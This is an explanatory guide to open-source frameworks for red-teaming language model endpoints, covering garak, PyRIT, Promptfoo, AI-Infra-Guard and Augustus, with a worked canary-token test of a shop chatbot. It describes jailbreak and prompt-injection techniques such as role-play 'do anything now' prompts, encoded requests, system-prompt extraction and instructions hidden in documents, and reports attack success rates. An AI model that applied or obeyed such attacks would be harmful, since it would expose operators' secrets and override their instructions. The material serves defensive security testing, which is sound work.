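# Open-source attack frameworks for testing language model endpoints: design, configuration and safe use

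## What attack frameworks are and how one test runs

An attack framework is a program that sends a collection of adversarial prompts to a language model, judges the replies and reports how often the model failed. Developers run them while building a product, security teams run them on products already in use, and outsiders run them for independent evaluations. Open-source frameworks include garak (backed by NVIDIA), PyRIT (from Microsoft), Promptfoo, AI-Infra-Guard (from Tencent) and Augustus (from the security company Praetorian).

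### Models, applications and attacks

A framework reaches a language model through an endpoint, the address where the model, or an application built on it, accepts requests and returns replies. The system being tested behind the endpoint is called the target, and it often includes more than a model. For example, a company building a customer-service chatbot typically takes a general-purpose model and begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that defines the chatbot's role and limits and is normally hidden from the customer. The company may also add filters, a store of documents to search, and tools that look up orders or issue refunds.

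Testing the bare model, with no system prompt or tools, shows how well the developer's safety training holds up. Testing the finished application shows how all the parts behave together, and a failure may come from any of them. Because the two tests measure different things, a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AI-Infra-Guard, gives an example of a training failure and an example of an application weakness. In the first, a model complies with a dangerous request because the request arrived in encoded form. In the second, a user talks an agent (a model with tools through which it can act) into disclosing its system prompt.

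A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from a user or document that the model follows instead of instructions from its operator, the organisation that runs the application. The two overlap, and toolmakers distinguish them differently. For example, the widely shared "do anything now" prompts tell a model to play a character without restrictions. Praetorian's *Introducing Augustus* lists them as jailbreaks, while *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) counts them among the options for testing prompt injection. Anyone comparing "prompt injection" results from two tools should first check which attacks each tool includes in that category.

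Red teaming, a term from the military, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses for its owner's benefit. A red team may send the same prompts as a hostile user, but it differs in its purpose and in having permission.

### What came before, and what the frameworks borrowed

Before there were frameworks, a tester who wanted to try a known attack on a language model had to find the code released with the research paper, if there was any. Derczynski and colleagues describe many of these attacks as research artefacts that need significant modification before they run in a general setting. They also cite in-depth interviews with red teamers, which found that online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord, were the main source of knowledge about practices and standards. Results obtained this way are hard to replicate and depend heavily on the tester's skill.

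garak's developers took their remedy from two older security programs. Nmap, which dates from 1997, sends packets to the machines on a network and works out from the answers which hosts and services are there. garak does the same with prompts in place of packets, and its detectors classify what comes back. Metasploit is a shared collection of exploit modules. When someone discovers a vulnerability, a contributor can write a module that demonstrates it, and others can then check their own systems for the flaw. In garak, likewise, a contributor who wants to add a new attack writes one self-contained piece of Python code, and it will run against any model that garak can reach.

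The analogy fails in two ways. First, an open network port will normally still be open a second later, but most applications let the model choose its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a leak on the next. If a chatbot gives way in 3% of its replies to a certain prompt, a single attempt will miss the weakness 97% of the time. Ten independent attempts will still miss it about 74% of the time, and a hundred about 5% of the time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own practice, describes estimating how likely a particular failure is as a benefit of automated testing at scale. Second, providers update models while they are live, sometimes from one day to the next, so even a scan that repeated every prompt many times last month may not apply to the current model.

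The other difference is in what counts as a finding. Whether a port is open is a fact about a machine, but whether a reply is a failure depends on what the operator wanted the model to do. Derczynski and colleagues write that a model with no policy has no failure mode, and that getting adversarial content out of it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue". A tester who scans without a policy will get a list of replies and have no way to tell which of them matter.

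They also conclude that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless, because each user configures the tool for a different context. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, by contrast, offers comparisons across models, and Yang and colleagues call their test of the model layer a benchmark-style assessment. The two positions differ less than they seem to. If a tester runs the same attacks with the same settings and detectors against two models, the difference between the scores is informative, at least about those attacks, but percentages from two differently configured scans can hardly be compared.

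### One test from start to finish

To test an online shop's customer-service chatbot, the shop's security team adds a dummy code, KESTREL-4417, to the system prompt with an instruction never to reveal it. The code opens nothing, so leaking it harms nobody. The team then tries to get the chatbot to give the code away. Because the code occurs nowhere else, its appearance in a reply is good evidence of a leak. Security people call a planted string like this a canary token. AI-Infra-Guard also uses canary tokens to verify findings against deployed agents.

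The instruction matters as much as the code, because it is the policy that the test checks. If KESTREL-4417 were a voucher for customers, the chatbot should reveal it. The test also makes no sense against the bare model, which has no system prompt and so nothing to leak.

In garak, the run starts with a command that names the target and the attack modules. An attack module, which garak calls a probe, is a self-contained piece of code or data that carries out one kind of attack. If the tester names none, garak tries every available probe. Suppose the module in this example holds 20 prompts that try in various ways to extract the contents of the system prompt. The simplest one just asks for the code.

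A controller, which garak calls a harness, decides what happens next and when to stop. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool's page in the Python package index, the default harness loads each probe in turn and reads from it which detectors to use. At this point the team could also switch on a transformation, which garak calls a buff, to change the prompt before it is sent, for example by translating or encoding it. For a first run, the team leaves the prompts unchanged.

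The framework then sends the prompts to the adapter, the component that translates between the framework and the endpoint. garak calls the adapter a generator, meaning any object that takes in text and returns text. The name confuses newcomers because the model usually does the generating. garak has ready-made generators for many commercial model providers and a general one for other web addresses, which the shop's chatbot would need. The general generator puts each prompt in the format the shop's endpoint expects, sends it, and extracts the answer's text from the response.

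garak sends each prompt more than once, ten times by default on NVIDIA's description, so 20 prompts produce 200 replies. The detector, the component that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, then goes through them. In this case its work is easy. The team has told it to search for KESTREL-4417, and either the string is there or it is not. Most tests offer no such string, and the detector must then be something more fallible, perhaps a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge.

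An evaluator turns the detector's results into a line of the report. If six of the 200 replies contain the code, the line reads FAIL, because a single bad reply is enough, and gives a failure rate of 3%. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the detector marks as successful. Readers new to garak may misread the counts on that line, which show how many replies passed. The shop's count would be 194 out of 200, while a clean result would be, for example, 840 out of 840.

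A model may also pass a test because it cannot understand the attack. On the same page, NVIDIA shows that an old GPT-3 variant failed only two of the encoding attacks, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model likely scored well because it could not decode most of the messages.

Besides the summary, garak writes a detailed log that records the prompt, settings, target's outputs and detector's results for each attempt. A separate hit log holds only the failures. The shop's hit log has six entries, and a person should read them all, if only to check whether they came from the same prompt.

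A tester using PyRIT builds the same test from separate components, which have different names. One of these names, "target", can be confusing because it ordinarily means the model or application under test, but PyRIT also uses it for the component that connects to that model or application.

| Part of the test | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack module | probe | no single counterpart: the tester pairs prompts with an attack |
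| Transformation | buff | converter |
| Adapter | generator | target |
| Controller | harness | attack (formerly orchestrator) |
| Detector | detector | scorer |

### The main projects

garak carries a copyright notice from 2023 in the name of Leon Derczynski, the first author of the 2024 paper. By the time of that paper he and two of his four co-authors had NVIDIA affiliations, and the code has since moved to NVIDIA's account on GitHub. On the project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, the developers write that the company backs garak and will continue to, and that NVIDIA and outside contributors both update it. The package index had version 0.15.0 in June 2026.

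According to Help Net Security's *PyRIT*, the tool began as a set of individual scripts that Microsoft's AI red team used in 2022, when it first began testing generative systems. The team added features as it encountered new products and risks, and Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT to the public on 22 February 2024. Version 1.2.1, the current release on Microsoft's *PyRIT* package page, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework for building custom tests. It can target complete applications as well as models, including through an automated web browser. Help Net Security adds that PyRIT is useful for taking over the more mundane tasks but does not replace manual red teaming.

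Promptfoo comes from software testing more than from security research. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes how users define test cases and model connections in a structured configuration file, which Promptfoo uses to run adversarial prompts against the endpoint. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, say that they founded the company in 2024 and that more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced its acquisition of Promptfoo on 9 March and plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI "coworkers". The founders have said that Promptfoo will remain open source.

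AI-Infra-Guard belongs to Zhuque Lab, a security research group at Tencent. The lab presented it as an open-source red-teaming platform in Tencent's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025). The project's front page, Tencent's *A.I.G*, lists releases from v4.0 in March 2026 to v4.1.14 in June. Newer versions have probably come out since, as a release tracker lists v4.6.0 (NewReleases' *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0*).

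Augustus is the newest of the five. Praetorian describes it as a reimplementation in the Go programming language, inspired by garak, and it keeps garak's vocabulary of probes, buffs, generators and detectors. Praetorian built it because its testers wanted one portable file to carry into a client's network without first installing Python. pkg.go.dev's *Augustus* (2026) dates the first tagged version to 6 February 2026. By 23 July the project had reached v0.14.8, which pkg.go.dev already marks as superseded.

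NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI all make language models, so most of these tools have, or will soon have, an owner with an interest in how models score. Open code partly reduces this concern, because anyone can inspect which attacks a tool contains and how it grades the replies.

### What a scan leaves out

A scan covers only the attacks that people have written down and the variations the framework can generate from them. Derczynski and colleagues concede that nobody can know all of a model's vulnerabilities, and they present garak as part of human assessment. If the shop's chatbot doesn't reveal its code in any of the 200 replies, the team has learned that these 20 prompts rarely or never work, but another prompt still might.

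garak measures how easily a tester can elicit certain behaviour from a language model. Its developers state that it does not deal with problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls. Suppose the chatbot passes every test, but the shop stores its conversation logs, including the system prompt, at a web address that requires no password. Anyone who finds the address can read KESTREL-4417 without using the chatbot, and garak's report will still show a pass. garak would also not detect an order-lookup service that returns any customer's details to any caller who guesses an order number.

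Such faults are ordinary, and Yang and colleagues count them among the most severe risks for AI software. Someone who finds a model server without authentication can use up its owner's expensive computing time, or steal or poison the models on it. A web server that exposes a configuration file by mistake can disclose the keys to an organisation's accounts with model providers. To find these faults, a tester needs to identify which software and version is running and check it against a list of known vulnerabilities, rather than send adversarial prompts. For flaws that are not yet on any list, a person or a tool has to analyse the source code.

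This is why AI-Infra-Guard has separate modules for infrastructure, the external tools a model can call, agent behaviour and the model itself. Praetorian splits the work between programs. Its earlier tool, Julius, identifies which model service is running at an endpoint, and Augustus then attacks it. The testing software needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the network. For example, AI-Infra-Guard's web interface has no authentication, and Tencent tells users not to deploy it on a public network.

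## How attack modules are written, catalogued and selected

The shop's scan in garak started with the name of an attack module. Each name refers to a small piece of code, and garak's developers designed the program so that a contributor can add another module without understanding the rest of the code.

### What a garak probe contains

garak's source code has one directory for each type of component: probes, detectors, generators, buffs, harnesses and evaluators. Each directory holds modules, usually single Python files, and each module defines one or more classes. A user runs the classes, which is why garak's names have two parts. In `encoding.InjectROT13`, `encoding` is the file and `InjectROT13` is a class in it.

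According to garak's documentation, each directory also has a file of base classes, which hold the behaviour that all components of one type share. A new component inherits that behaviour except where its author overrides it. The base class for probes supplies the routine that passes the prompts through any buffs, sends them and logs the replies. It stores each prompt with its replies in a record called an "attempt".

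For attacks that need an extra step, garak has hooks, which are functions an author can fill in. One hook runs just before a prompt is sent and can, for instance, change the generator's settings. Another can restore the settings afterwards. An author can also replace the whole routine, but in garak's developer guide the maintainers advise overriding as little as possible.

A typical probe is therefore a list of prompts with labels. The table lists the labels that garak's maintainers ask for in *Writing a Probe*, plus a few optional ones.

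| Attribute | What the author enters | What garak does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `prompts` | the attack's prompts | sends them to the target |
| `primary_detector` | the detector that suits this attack | runs it on the replies |
| `extended_detectors` | further detectors, if any | runs them when the user asks for a thorough check |
| `goal` | the aim, phrased as a command | shows it in the probe's description |
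| `intent` | a code for the behaviour the attack tries to elicit | attaches it to every attempt |
| `tags` | categories from outside taxonomies | filters probes and groups results |
| `tier` | the probe's importance | filters probes and weights a summary score |
| `active` | whether the probe belongs in default scans | includes it or leaves it out |
| `doc_uri` | a link to a paper, blog post or social media post | shows it in the probe's description |

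The default harness creates each selected probe and chooses detectors from the probe's detector entries. Neither the harness nor the detectors contain a list of attacks, so a contributor can add a new attack by writing a class that names its detector, without editing the harness or existing detectors.

A user can override this pairing by choosing detectors by hand. garak then switches to a harness that applies every chosen detector to every probe's replies. The maintainers call this thorough, but they also warn in garak's documentation that some comparisons make little sense. For example, a detector that searches for KESTREL-4417 would give a clean result on a probe that tries to elicit insults, even if the chatbot had replied with insults.

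### The planted-code module

The shop's test needs a probe and a detector. In garak they would go into two files, one in each directory. In pseudocode they look like this:

```
class PlantedCode(Probe):
    goal = "make the chatbot reveal a code from its system prompt"
    intent = "T009ignore"
    tags = ["owasp:llm01"]
    doc_uri = address of the shop's test plan
    active = False
    primary_detector = "plantedcode.CodeInReply"
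    prompts = lines of the file "planted_code_prompts.txt"
```

class CodeInReply(Detector):
    code = the setting "planted_code"      # here KESTREL-4417

    function detect(attempt):
        for each reply in attempt:
            score 1 if the reply contains code, otherwise 0
        return the scores
```

The probe inherits the code for sending prompts, repeating them and writing logs. Its intent code is the one garak's maintainers use in their example of a probe that tries to make a target disregard its system prompt. Its tag places it under prompt injection in a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

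The team has set `active` to False because the code appears only in the system prompt of the shop's chatbot. Any other target would always pass the probe, which would make the reported results look better than they should. Keeping the code in a setting lets the team change it after each round of testing without editing the module.

For testing probes, garak includes a dummy generator that returns blank text and a detector that passes everything. The team can run the probe with both before its first real scan. This confirms that the probe loads and finishes but doesn't test the new detector, so the team should also give that detector one reply that contains the code and one that does not.

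### Assembling a test from parts

In PyRIT, the team would build the equivalent of `PlantedCode` from separate components instead of writing a single file. It would put its 20 prompts in a dataset, choose an attack that sends each prompt once, connect a target to the shop's endpoint and add a scorer that searches for the code. A tester can reuse the prompts from one attack in another, stack several converters, or use a placeholder, such as a target that only prints the prompts, for a dry run.

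PyRIT lists its available components in registries, which a program can search by name. Class registries list the kinds of target, scorer or converter that exist, and instance registries list the ones that someone has already configured, such as a target with the shop's address filled in. Microsoft also packages common combinations of components as scenarios, so that a tester can run a standard evaluation without choosing every part.

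This arrangement helps most with attacks that involve more than one system. Suppose the shop's chatbot reads documents from suppliers, and the team wants to know whether an instruction hidden in a document can make the chatbot reveal the code. In PyRIT, the storage account that receives the document can be one target and the chatbot another. garak's standard routine works with a single generator, so anyone writing a similar probe would have to write the upload step separately or replace the routine. garak's maintainers expect most problems to arise when the routine is replaced.

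A garak probe comes with a suitable detector, but someone who builds a PyRIT test by hand has to know which scorer suits the prompts. If they attach an unrelated scorer, the resulting percentage will look as valid as any other. Scenarios reduce this risk for the cases they cover.

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that relies on registries even more heavily. It has separate components for the model, the dataset, the attack, the judge and the evaluator (which computes the final metrics), and each type has its own registry. To add an attack, a researcher writes a class that inherits from the base attack class. A Python decorator, which is one extra line above the class, registers it under a short name. A configuration file then lists the names of the components, and a central orchestrator assembles and runs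 them.

The configuration file makes it easy to change one part of a test and keep the rest constant, for example to run each of OpenRT's 37 attack methods with the same dataset and judge. OpenRT suits research comparisons like this better than the shop's problem. Its judges score replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful instruction). Revealing a dummy code does not fit on that scale, so the team would have to write and register its own judge.

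When an attack crashes in OpenRT, the orchestrator logs the error, records the attempt as unsuccessful and continues, so one faulty module cannot stop a long experiment. But crashed attempts count as failures in the attack success rate, so a bug in the attack could make the target look robust. Anyone adding a module should check the error log before trusting a success rate of zero.

Wang and colleagues rate their own framework's extensibility as high and PyRIT's as medium, meaning that additions require complex code changes. The rating seems harsh for ordinary additions, since Microsoft designed converters, scorers and targets to be self-contained. It is fairer for an attack that does not fit PyRIT's existing structure. Microsoft asks contributors to work with the maintainers when designing changes to the architecture or to the memory that stores conversations.

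Augustus is similar to garak, but it is written in Go and ships as a single portable file, so adding a probe written in Go requires rebuilding the program. Its components register themselves when the program starts. The documentation on pkg.go.dev also describes probe templates in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, which let users define probes without writing Go.

None of these modules can move between frameworks unchanged, because each inherits from its own framework's base classes. Developers rewrite them instead, as Praetorian did for Augustus. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*, a family of PyRIT tests, imitate garak's encoding probes using PyRIT's own components. The same well-known attack can therefore exist in several versions, and correcting one does not correct the others.

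### Separating how one asks from what one asks for

An attack prompt combines a way of asking with something to ask for. A tester might try the same role-play first to extract the shop's code and then to get an insult. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* calls the way of asking the "technique" and the behaviour it aims at the "intent".

Most garak probes fix both the attack technique and the kind of content sought. The maintainers want contributors to name a probe after its technique, so they prefer `swap.Character` to `violence.Violence` for a probe that swaps characters to obtain violent content. They say `violence.Violence` would almost suit a detector. A detector has to recognise a particular kind of content, largely regardless of how the tester obtained it.

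A newer type of probe, the `IntentProbe`, contains only a technique, and the user chooses the intents when starting the run. Each intent has one or more stubs, which are short commands describing the behaviour. The probe's author writes a function that turns a stub into one or more prompts. garak labels every attempt with its intent, and the harness then looks up the detectors for that intent, whereas for an ordinary probe it reads them from the probe.

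To cover every combination of 20 techniques and 30 intents with ordinary probes, contributors would have to write 600 of them. If they write techniques and intents separately, they need only 50 pieces. This does not reduce the number of requests, however. At 30 prompts per combination and ten replies per prompt, the full set of combinations would require 180,000 replies, so most users will want to run only part of it.

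The intents come from garak's "trait typology", a catalogue of model behaviours. Each code starts with C (chat), T (tasks), M (meta) or S (safety), followed by three digits for the category and an optional suffix for a specific behaviour. For example, S005 is toxicity and S005hate is the use of hate speech. The maintainers collected behaviours described in the research literature as targets of attacks or aids to them, along with some discussed by alignment researchers. They do not claim that the list is complete.

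After such a run, garak's report presents the results as a grid of techniques and intents. Derczynski and colleagues had already suggested this kind of grid in *garak*, with attack strategies on one axis and possible vulnerabilities on the other. The following example uses invented figures for the shop's chatbot, with each percentage based on 200 replies.

| Technique | Reveals the planted code | Promises a refund against shop policy | Insults the customer |
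|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Role-play | 3% | 14% | 1% |
| Encoded request | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The row for plain requests is the baseline for the others. The chatbot never reveals the code when someone simply asks, but it does so in 3% of replies to the role-play, so the technique seems to make a difference. With refunds, the role-play adds only two percentage points, which is well within chance at this sample size. The chatbot already makes bad promises to customers who use no trick, so the team should fix the instructions on refunds before it worries about jailbreaks. The low figure for encoded requests may only mean that the model often failed to decode them.

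garak's developers use the word "policy" for what a model does without any adversarial technique, and they want garak to measure this first. In the earlier discussion of the tool, a policy was what the operator wants. garak's current documentation covers both senses: someone can write down which behaviours a target should show, and garak can compare that with the behaviours it observed. A behaviour can be allowed, disallowed or left without a position, and a specific behaviour with no entry of its own takes the value of its parent category.

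In July 2026, the maintainers described context-aware scanning as experimental and incomplete, citing the number of detectors they would have to write and validate. If an intent has no detector, garak cannot grade the replies it produces, and a setting controls whether such intents run. Some techniques make no sense with certain intents, so an author can list the intents that a technique should never use.

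Intent-based assessment is already in commercial use. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains how customers can run one against a bare model or a model combined with guardrails. Customers should check which intents have detectors before they read an empty cell as a good result.

### Tags and tiers

Garak defines its own intent codes, but security teams often have to report in categories that others have defined, and tags let them do this. Besides OWASP's list, garak's tags cover the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open archive run by a non-profit community, and a set of language model "risk cards". A single probe can have several tags. According to garak's configuration guide, for example, a probe that tries to obtain Windows product keys has tags for an AVID security category, an OWASP risk, a risk card on illegal information and a quality category.

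The user can choose which taxonomy the report uses for its top-level groups. The same replies can look better or worse depending on this choice. Suppose two failed probes share an OWASP category but belong to different AVID categories. The report shows one weak area when grouped by OWASP and two when grouped by AVID. Derczynski and colleagues therefore advise users to pick a taxonomy that fits the target's context. A team that compares reports over time should also use the same one each time.

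Tags describe only a probe's subject, so garak also sorts probes into four tiers to indicate which are worth a user's time. Two of the tiers use a z-score, which compares the target's pass rate with the average for a reference set of models.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A low pass rate or z-score may be a problem | "do anything now" prompts; attempts to produce terminal control codes |
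| 2 | A low z-score may be a problem | requests for malicious code; replay of copyrighted text |
| 3 | The result depends on context | encoded prompts; unsafe file formats |
| 9 | Duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating or non-adversarial | |

Garak's documentation sets out three principles behind the tiers. A probe ranks higher if failure indicates a security risk, if the conditions needed to exploit the failure are common, or if the probe tests resistance to adversarial prompts. Security here means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data. Getting a model to say something rude can embarrass its owner but is not a security failure under this definition.

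These rankings can be wrong for a particular application. The shop would probably care more about insults to customers than about terminal control codes, which matter only if software displays the chatbot's replies in a terminal. The maintainers accept this and tell users to treat a tier 3 probe as tier 2 if it fits their use case. New probes default to tier 9 unless the author sets another tier. The shop's `PlantedCode` has no tier set, so it falls into tier 9 even though it is the team's most relevant test.

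The tier also affects garak's optional summary score. According to *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the score gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2 and ignores the other tiers, so the planted code could leak in every reply without changing it.

### Choosing what to run

NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* still describes the older way of selecting probes for one of the company's products. Users list categories or individual probes and can narrow the result by tag, but they cannot specify any to exclude. To run all but one probe from a large family, they have to list the others by name.

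garak now has a single option, `--spec`, and the command reference for version 0.17.2.pre1 marks the separate options for probes, tags and buffs as deprecated. The syntax, which garak's *run.spec selection grammar* defines, joins selectors with commas. A selector can name a module or class, a tag, a tier or an intent, and a minus sign in front excludes whatever it names. For example, `probes.dan,-probes.dan.DanInTheWild` selects the active probes in the `dan` module except one. Tiers are inclusive, so `tier:2` means tiers 1 and 2.

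Since `PlantedCode` is inactive, selecting its module alone would run nothing, so the shop's team has to give the full class name, `probes.plantedcode.PlantedCode`. If the user does not specify any intents, an `IntentProbe` covers the whole safety branch and nothing else. The code T009ignore belongs to the tasks branch, so a team that wants to try other techniques against it has to add `intent:T009ignore` and make sure that a suitable detector exists.

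Intent selectors apply only to probes of the `IntentProbe` type. They do not filter the ordinary probes in a run, even though those have intent codes too, so adding `intent:S005` to a full scan does not limit it to toxicity.

### Keeping a collection useful

If probes are easy to add, a collection can grow faster than anyone can maintain it. Maintainers have to review each probe's code and keep it working. Each probe in garak's default scans also makes every full run slower and more expensive for users. A probe with 30 prompts, at ten replies per prompt, adds 300 requests.

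Garak's maintainers accept a probe only if it is novel, demonstrated and substantial. It must differ from existing probes, and a paper or experiment must show that it gets a model to do something it would not otherwise do. To count as substantial, the maintainers regard 30 varied prompts as a reasonable minimum, because garak gives every probe a percentage score and a percentage from one prompt means little. The prompts can come from templates, but 30 near-copies of one sentence would reach that number without adding much variety.

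Contributors must also document their code and write tests for it, and every contribution has to pass garak's automated test suite. Maintainers review almost all contributions by hand. They look mainly for security tests, since content safety and bias are outside the project's main scope, according to its contributor guide. The shop's module, with 20 prompts, would be too small. The team could offer a general version with more prompts and a configurable code, but they would still have to show that existing probes don't already test for the same thing.

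These checks filter what enters the collection, but they cannot stop a good probe from going stale. Once a prompt is public, developers can train their models to refuse it, and a model may learn the wording without getting better at resisting the technique. Derczynski and colleagues expect this to make fixed tests less useful quickly, because defenders have a reason to score well on known attacks whether or not the improvement generalises. They found the same problem in the data they used to train an attack-generating model. The data consisted of conversations that Anthropic had published in 2022, and they call it "somewhat stale" because other developers had already used it to make their models safer.

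Wang and colleagues report a related pattern for models available by the start of 2026. They conclude that fixed templates are becoming less effective and that safety training overfits to them. Success rates differed widely between models. One method that combines known jailbreak templates succeeded in 0% of attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, 7% on GPT-5.2 and 98.5% on Mistral Large 3. EvoSynth, in which several cooperating models evolve new attacks, succeeded in at least 74% of attempts on each of the ten multimodal models in the comparison.

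The results are consistent with templates going stale but do not prove it, because the researchers compared attacks at one point in time and did not observe any template becoming weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have learned the templates, or it may be harder to attack in general, since it also did better than the other nine models against EvoSynth. More elaborate attacks do not always work better. RedQueen, which spreads its request over several turns, succeeded less than 6% of the time on nine of the ten models. Measuring staleness directly would require running the same prompts on successive versions of a model, alongside newly written prompts that use the same technique.

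Maintainers have reason not to delete old probes too early, because models differ in which attacks they resist. A template that no longer works on one company's model may work nearly every time on another's, and rerunning an old probe is an easy way to notice that an update has removed a protection. The risk is that testers will take a pass on old prompts as evidence that a model resists new ones.

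garak's developers try to counter staleness by changing the material. Some probes build their prompts from templates during the run. The attack-generating model can also learn from garak's own scans, because garak stores successful attempts locally and can use them for retraining. That keeps the attacks closer to what works now, at least for the kinds of target that the user has already scanned.

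A changing collection also makes old and new scores hard to compare. The maintainers of garak say that its scores are intentionally not stable over time. They expect an unchanged target to get a worse summary score in most cases when it is tested with a newer version. A team that wants to know whether its chatbot has improved should therefore use the same garak version and settings for each test.

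## Connecting a framework to an endpoint and configuring a run

To run `PlantedCode` against the chatbot, the shop's team needs an adapter that fits the shop's endpoint. The ready-made adapters for the large model providers need little more than a model name and a key. A company's chatbot has its own request format, login and way of returning a reply, and the team has to describe all three.

Walton (2026) reports in *LLMHaxor Update* that connecting a framework to an application has become easier. A year earlier, Walton, who tests applications for the security company TrustedSec, had to write adapters before PyRIT or a similar framework could reach a client's application. With garak and Augustus, adjusting a JSON query is now often enough. Testers still have to deal with the usual problems of web applications, such as keeping a session alive, obtaining access tokens and noticing when they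 expire.

### What an adapter does

The adapter first builds a request by placing the prompt in the field where the endpoint expects it. For PyRIT's generic web adapter, the tester copies a real request from the browser's developer tools and marks the prompt's position with a placeholder. Microsoft warns in PyRIT's reference documentation that the adapter cannot insert the prompt if the placeholder is missing. The chatbot would then receive the copied message, such as "Where is my order?", every time, and 200 harmless answers to it would look like a perfect score. Quotation marks and line breaks inside a prompt can also make a JSON request invalid, so the example in Microsoft's *HTTP Target* uses a converter to escape them.

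Next, the adapter authenticates, usually with a fixed key or a temporary token. A temporary token can expire during a long scan. The commercial product described in Palo Alto Networks' *Build a Custom Target Adapter* handles this with a separate function for obtaining a token. The platform stores the token and calls the function again when it expires.

The adapter must also handle the session. Many chatbots store the conversation on the server and recognise the customer by a cookie or session number. Each `PlantedCode` attempt should start a new session, because a chatbot may repeat an earlier refusal or leak that is still in its conversation. An attack over several turns must keep the same session from one message to the next. According to Microsoft, PyRIT's generic web adapter does not handle conversation history, even when the application would allow it. Attacks that set a system prompt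 or edit earlier messages often need one of PyRIT's chat adapters instead.

The adapter extracts the chatbot's text from each response, using either a field path or a search pattern that the tester supplies. This method assumes one complete response per request, but Walton finds that chat functions increasingly stream their answers over WebSockets, connections that stay open while the text arrives in pieces. He therefore added a proxy to his tool, LLMHaxor, that collects the pieces and presents them as an ordinary web response.

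Finally, the adapter decides what to do when a request fails. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, HTTP status code 429 with the label `slow_down` means the client's request rate rose too quickly, and 503 means the model is overloaded. In both cases, OpenAI asks clients to wait before retrying, and to use the wait time in the response if there is one.

According to Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry*, PyRIT makes up to ten attempts when it gets rate-limit errors or empty replies, with waits that grow from 5 to 220 seconds. It does not retry after a failed login, since retrying would not help. If a judge model returns malformed JSON, PyRIT queries it again, up to ten times. Each of those queries can itself take ten attempts, so a single verdict can take up to 100 requests.

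### A configuration for the shop's chatbot

garak's generic adapter is for REST endpoints, which accept ordinary web requests. The team describes its endpoint in a JSON file. The values below are placeholders.

```
{
  "rest": {
    "RestGenerator": {
      "name": "shop chatbot, test copy",
      "uri": "ADDRESS_OF_TEST_ENDPOINT",
      "method": "post",
      "key_env_var": "SHOP_TEST_KEY",
      "headers": {
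        "Authorization": "Bearer $KEY",
        "Content-Type": "application/json"
      },
      "req_template_json_object": { "message": "$INPUT" },
      "response_json": true,
      "response_json_field": "$.reply.text",
      "request_timeout": 60,
      "ratelimit_codes": [429, 503],
      "skip_codes": []
    }
  }
}
```

The explanations and defaults in this table come from the adapter's page in garak's documentation.

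| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `name` | A label for the service; by default, its address |
| `uri` | The endpoint's address |
| `method` | The type of web request; `post` is the default |
| `key_env_var` | The environment variable (a named value stored outside the file) that holds the key |
| `headers` | Information that accompanies every request; garak replaces `$KEY` with the key |
| `req_template_json_object` | The body of the request; garak replaces `$INPUT` with the prompt |
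| `response_json` | Whether the response is JSON; the default is false |
| `response_json_field` | The field with the chatbot's text; a value that starts with `$` is a path to a nested field |
| `request_timeout` | How many seconds to wait for a response; the default is 20 |
| `ratelimit_codes` | Status codes after which garak waits and retries; the default is 429 alone |
| `skip_codes` | Status codes after which garak gives up on that reply; they take precedence over the retry codes |

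The file contains the name of the variable instead of the key, so the team can share it without giving away access. A fixed template like this cannot open a new session for each attempt, so if the shop's endpoint needs that, the team has to write a small class that extends the REST adapter.

### Settings that change the result

The endpoint determines which model version responds, regardless of what the tester writes in the configuration. The `name` field above is only a label, and PyRIT's adapter for Azure Machine Learning also uses the model name only for identification. The team should ask whoever runs the chatbot for the exact version and whether it might change during the scan.

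Even on a bare model, the system prompt can differ from what the tester expects. According to the May 2026 documentation, garak's core configuration contains a one-sentence default system prompt. garak passes this prompt to chat models if the adapter supports system prompts, unless the probe sets its own. The shop's request template has no place for a system prompt, so the chatbot will use the one that contains KESTREL-4417.

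Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising it makes replies to the same prompt vary more and unusual replies more common. The team should test at the temperature its customers get. The garak template has placeholders only for the prompt and the key, so a tester has to write the temperature into the request to set it, and the application may ignore it.

If the maximum reply length is too short, a leak can go unnoticed because the reply ends before the code appears. Providers measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PyRIT's adapter for locally run Hugging Face models stops at 20 new tokens by default, and its Azure Machine Learning adapter stops at 400. For some reasoning models, the limit also covers hidden reasoning, so a model can reach it before writing any of the visible answer.

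The team should set the number of replies per prompt explicitly, because the defaults differ between sources. NVIDIA's package page for garak gives a default of ten, the core configuration in garak's documentation sets it to five, and Red Hat's garak-based assessment uses two. If each reply has a 3% chance of containing a leak, the chance of seeing at least one leak from a given prompt is 26% with ten replies, 14% with five and 6% with two.

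The scan can find only what the selected modules test for, and the chatbot's filters affect what reaches the detector. A run with the filters on shows what a customer could extract. A second run on a test copy with the filters off shows how well the model resists without them. If the code leaks in 3% of replies without filters and in none with them, the shop depends on its filters to stop those leaks.

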